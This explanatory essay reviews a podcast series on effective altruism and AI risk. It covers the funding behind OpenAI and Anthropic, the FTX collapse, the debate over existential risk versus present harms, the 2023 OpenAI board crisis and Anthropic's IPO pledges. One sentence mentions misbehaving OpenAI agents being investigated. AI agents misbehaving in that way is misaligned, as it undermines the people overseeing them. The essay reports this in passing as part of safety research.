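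Musk wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI, did not get it, and left in February 2018. In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them limited profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and in January 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion.

Longoria says briefly that OpenAI, "founded by a billionaire", raised the funds for the largest language model anyone had seen, and that investors like Microsoft then "poured millions more dollars" into its successors. Musk had left a year before GPT-2, the model she describes, and Microsoft's first investment alone was $1 billion. Listeners may conclude that billionaires frightened of AI paid for ChatGPT, when most of the money came from Microsoft, which hoped for a return.

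### Anthropic, FTX and the crash

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and then started Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other colleagues. Fortune (2026) says seven former OpenAI leaders founded the company. Longoria mentions it only as a competitor whose chief executive hopes to build "machines of loving grace". Effective altruist money played a much larger part in Anthropic's early years than in OpenAI's.

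This time the money came as investment. Unlike a donor who makes a grant, an investor owns part of the company and can grow rich if it succeeds. Anthropic announced a first round of $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round. He was a co-founder of Skype who had come to worry about AI through Yudkowsky's writing. Moskovitz invested his own money, separately from Open Philanthropy's grants. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested, though he was not an effective altruist.

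In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million. Bankman-Fried led the round, and about $500 million of it came from his companies. That was about 70% of the roughly $700 million Anthropic had announced by then.

Bankman-Fried was also giving money away. In February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to support longtermist projects. The fund, which MacAskill advised, aimed to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed around $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other causes. By then Vox had also accepted its separate grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation.

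On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Bankman-Fried had been using his customers' deposits, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. Grantees that had already been paid also risked losing the money. Effective Ventures, then the umbrella charity for 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankrupt estate.

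Anthropic kept its $500 million because it had sold shares in exchange, and those shares now belonged to FTX's estate. The administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors. The largest buyer in the first sale was an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi. The estate would probably have made more by waiting until Anthropic's share sale in 2026. The crash left charities that had taken Bankman-Fried's gifts short of money, while Anthropic kept growing.

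### The sums side by side

| Date | From | To | Sum | Kind and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Grant for work on AI risk |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Grant for general support, with a board seat |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Georgetown University | $55 million | Grant for research on security and technology policy |
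| July 2019 | Microsoft | OpenAI | $1 billion | Commercial investment |
| May 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million | Investment in a new company |
| April 2022 | FTX companies | Anthropic | About $500 million | Investment, most of a $580 million round |
| February–September 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Many recipients | About $160 million | Grants committed, only partly for AI |
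| January 2023 | Microsoft | OpenAI | $10 billion | Commercial investment |

Bankman-Fried's companies put more into Anthropic in one funding round than Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk in eight years. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was 20 times as large as theirs, and more than 300 times as large as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Once the technology looked profitable, philanthropists could pay for only a small fraction of it.

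At the end of the first episode, one of the AI ethicists complains that thinking in hypotheticals "sucks up all of the money and the resources". The early figures don't support the word "all". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that by 2017 a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, run by centres at MIT and Harvard, had raised $26 million. That was nearly as much as Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI that year. In 2018 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing, more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk up to 2022. The complaint may be fairer for later years, as Open Philanthropy's programme grew.

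### Ideas, staff and votes

People worried about AI influenced the companies through their ideas, their money, the staff they supplied and the seats they held on boards. The first episode is nearly all about ideas, but it omits a better example than Altman's tweet, in which a rationalist's argument drew a statement of policy from one of OpenAI's leaders. In January 2016, within a month of the company's launch, somebody sent Musk an essay from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, which argued that giving powerful AI away to everyone could be dangerous. Musk passed it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI later published the exchange to show that Musk had known its plans. Open Philanthropy also listed the essay among the sources for its grant.

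Longoria notices that some people at LessOnline work for OpenAI and its competitors, and says that Yudkowsky helped to inspire a new career in AI safety, but she doesn't describe how anyone came to take such a job. Amodei and Christiano would have made good subjects, since they advised a funder worried about AI while working for the company it funded. Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic in 2025.

The episode does not mention board seats, though a director can do things that a blogger or a donor can't, such as dismiss a chief executive. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife Daniela Amodei helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board the same year and was still there when it briefly removed Altman in 2023. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was a director of Anthropic until 2024. Bankman-Fried was never a director there,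 and his companies' Anthropic shares carried no votes, although he had paid Anthropic nearly seventeen times as much as Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI.

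## The dispute over the movement's money and influence

Longoria ends her first episode with speakers she does not yet name. One calls Yudkowsky's argument "word salad", and another complains that hypothetical disasters take all the money. They speak for the AI ethicists, and in its listing for the second episode, *Good Robot #2*, Vox asks whether anyone takes the ethicists' concerns seriously.

Other critics had made similar complaints in print since ChatGPT came out. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that the real harm AI causes deserves more attention than "end-of-humanity hype", and *Nature*'s editors asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Some of these critics are complaining about money and others about attention, and the evidence for the two complaints is quite different.

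### Money and attention

Effective altruists answer that they went into AI safety because hardly anyone else was paying for it. The figures up to 2022 mostly support them, and so do some later ones. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025, a similar coalition, Humanity AI, promised $500 million over five years. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's big call for technical safety research offered about $40 million. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so the comparison is rough, but AI safety was clearly not receiving all the philanthropic money for AI.

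If its staff had never heard of superintelligence, Open Philanthropy would probably have spent its AI safety money on more mosquito nets rather than on research on biased algorithms. The funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it sought more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, still pays for a great many nets. In August 2026 it made its largest grant yet to the Against Malaria Foundation, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has since promised the charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

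The complaint about attention is harder to dismiss, because ministers have limited time for AI and any time they spend on extinction leaves less for issues like facial recognition. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editors, notes that by 2023 politicians were discussing existential risk from AI in the White House and Downing Street. That November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

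Still, talk of extinction may not have caused the shift. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT drew interest and investment into AI, and faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. The paper concedes that such talk could distract if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not exist, and explicitly played down present harm.

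### Do frightening headlines crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits, each in five headlines with short opening texts. The fourth group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content of the texts would differ.

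Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the difference between people who read about existential threats and people who read nothing.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
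| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2), just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance. One result, the 0.42 fall in the second study, looks like distraction, but it did not appear in the larger third study. Otherwise, the headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction and left their other worries roughly unchanged. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

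People who already disliked the distraction argument were delighted by the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Hoes had checked the claim and that it "simply is not true". This overstates the result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats it as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

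A foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on two causes, even though a person can worry about both at once. The people who divide such budgets are also few and unusual, and reading five headlines would hardly change what Moskovitz thinks about AI. The experiments measured 19 outcomes, including support for a petition and for AI policies, but not how donors or ministries allocate money. To settle the question, someone would have to follow particular funders over several years and find out what they cut when they took up AI safety.

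### Yudkowsky's complaint

The ethicists think too many people listened to Yudkowsky, while he thinks people listened to the wrong part of what he said. In an exchange carried by The TED AI Show, Longoria asked him at LessOnline whether he was gratified to see his ideas in the mainstream. He answered that things were going terribly and said, "I did not get the thing I wanted."

His warnings probably influenced who founded the companies, and perhaps when, but it is much less clear that they brought the technology itself closer. Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make today's models possible, has admitted that for years he played down his colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He writes that he believed what he needed to believe to go on doing the work he loved. Much of the science came from people like him, who didn't need predictions of superintelligence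 to find it interesting.

Some funders' advisers also feared that a warning could backfire. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took seriously the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon, but demanded confidentiality because they expected others who heard this to conclude that AI was important to get into and to miss the danger. Piper calls this same mistake predictable. Keeping quiet also had a drawback, since it left the public with Open Philanthropy's published forecasts, which put powerful AI further off.

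Those forecasts are the target of the post that began the discussion. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists generally, of badly underestimating both how soon AI would come and how likely it was to end in ruin. Worse, he thought, these beliefs had controlled the money. He gave two examples:

- Ajeya Cotra's report of 2020 estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her median answer was about 30 years away.
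- Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, divided the route to catastrophe into stages, gave each a probability and multiplied them, which came to about 5%. Yudkowsky considers this a fallacy, because a long enough chain of moderate numbers always gives a small one. Six stages at 60% each come to less than 5%.

Yudkowsky compared the effect to a passenger on a sinking ship shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, while a man in a far more expensive suit announces a 10% chance of serious flooding within the week. Yudkowsky said in advance that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 would not excuse anyone. Karnofsky had given a very similar estimate in 2016 as his reason for spending money on the problem.

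Several of the people he was describing replied. MacAskill wrote that Toby Ord, whom he considered a typical Oxford effective altruist, had said in 2017 that the median estimate for AGI was 15 years away. Ord then gave the results of an exercise he had run that year at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. Eight people, including Ord, had drawn curves showing when they expected AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. These results are good evidence against the charge as it applies to Oxford. They do not show who controlled funding, because the institute received grants from Open Philanthropy but did not decide who got them.

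A researcher who had worked at the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded also replied, on LessWrong. The commenter agreed that Open Philanthropy's view in 2020 amounted to AGI in roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, but thought this had made little difference to grants for technical research. Researchers plan for AI arriving soon anyway, because that is the future they have the best chance of influencing. Open Philanthropy's staff had refused to tell the centre their view on one question, for fear that grantees would adapt their own views to please them. The commenter also credited the staff with acting on the chance of AGI within two decades when almost nobody else did.

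Yudkowsky now looks closer to the truth on timing than the 2020 report. In the 80,000 Hours Podcast's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), Cotra said she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any task done remotely from a computer by the early 2030s. In March 2026 she published an article admitting that she had underestimated AI again. But Matthew Barnett pointed out to Yudkowsky that the report had defined its subject more strictly, as software that would make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. Barnett still expects that only around 2045.

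By contrast, nothing has yet happened that would settle how likely extinction is. Estimates of that chance may also have mattered more for the grants. A funder who thinks extinction nearly certain will pay for campaigns to stop the companies, while one who puts the chance at 10% has more reason to pay for research and seek influence inside the companies. Open Philanthropy took roughly the second approach. The Berkeley researcher, who defended its technical grants, did not claim to know whether it had been unwilling to fund public warnings.

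### Five days at OpenAI

The best test of the movement's influence from the inside came on 17 November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. The other two were Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. Toner and McCauley could not have carried out the dismissal alone, though many people described it as an effective altruist coup.

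Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too. The employees had personal reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for his return. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

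Toner said the following year that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had given directors inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The two accounts are compatible, since directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about it. The board majority had the legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked the support of OpenAI's staff and the company that funded their work, and its decision was reversed within a week. Open Philanthropy had paid for a say in OpenAI's decisions six years earlier.

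### Giving away Anthropic

Anthropic is a different case because people with long-standing ties to the movement helped found it, and some are now extremely rich. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, writes that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another founder, first bonded as doctoral students. While sharing a car to an event, they talked about how to find the charities that would do the most good. Kaplan later joked about how much money they had to give away back then.

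Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their holdings, and at that price the pledged shares were worth $112 billion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, found that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders have not settled on recipients or dates, and may have to wait up to a year before they can sell all their shares. If they keep their promise and own roughly equal amounts, each will still have about $4 billion at the offer price.

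Two other sources of money are more certain. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. About half its staff have joined a donation programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, one for one for newer employees and three for one for longer-serving ones. Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at a price of $95. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

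Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Singer told Pollard it was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to do something about extreme poverty. Anthropic has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, which is closer to the ethicists' concerns than to Yudkowsky's. But even 1% of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, nearly four times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk by the end of 2022, so the complaint about money could become much fairer than it was when Longoria broadcast it.

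Safety groups already depend uncomfortably on this wealth. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate misbehaving OpenAI agents in 2026, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, names Coefficient Giving as the funder and says the next wave of such money was waiting for AI companies to sell shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks what would happen if the companies lost 80% of their value. One commenter on Chen's questions thought it might not matter much, because safety money would be less urgently needed if AI had stalled. That is some reassurance in a crash, but less if governments slow the companies down because they are dangerous, since the movement would then lose money because of a policy it had asked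 for.

### Stay or leave?

Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, argues for working inside AI companies. He says a company that keeps up with its competitors and cares about safety can find precautions cheap enough for the others to copy, and can show governments what is practical. A charity with no leading model of its own would struggle to do either. Karnofsky has a personal interest in the company because he is married to one of its seven founders, but his argument can be judged on its merits.

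In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy makes a related case for quiet work. He credits dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, with export controls on chips, AI companies' own safety policies and a draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. He thinks public argument may be necessary but is a small part of the job. If he is right, the movement has done more through rules for the whole industry than through OpenAI's board.

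Several people who tried working inside AI companies have given up on that approach. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's. Benton was moving to METR, an independent evaluator, as Cotra had done. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a similar warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says the new development was that important staff who had not left agreed publicly that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. Coxon had described colleagues who accepted the race as a fact and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

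In an open letter to researchers, published by the newsletter Transformer on 8 October, Bengio (2026) asked such people to leave. He agreed with Karnofsky's main premise that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety work was failing to slow the race, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. The week before, he had briefed the United Nations Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches. They also said the world needed to slow down, but Bengio thought they were not acting as if they believed it.

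Those speeches are remarkable given how few people took Yudkowsky seriously in 2010. The heads of two leading AI companies now describe the danger much as the people who first warned of it did, yet they continue to build AI. The weakness of Bengio's remedy is that if everyone who worries about catastrophe leaves, the computers will still be in the hands of the people who worry least.

He uses the letter partly to recruit people to an alternative, his nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero started with $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. By October 2026, Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million, making governments much larger backers than its original donors.

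### "Who, me?"

Longoria's last episode turns to what people who don't work at companies like Anthropic can do. She took up a similar theme on TED Tech's *AI, “normies,” and ethical consumption algorithms with Julia Longoria* (2025), where she discussed the split among AI researchers. The conversation also covered AI companies' "pilfering" of work by authors and journalists, and algorithms that might help people to consume ethically and find better information. On these present-day problems, she sounds closer to the ethicists than to Yudkowsky. Consumers also have more say over where they get their news than over whether anyone builds a superintelligence.
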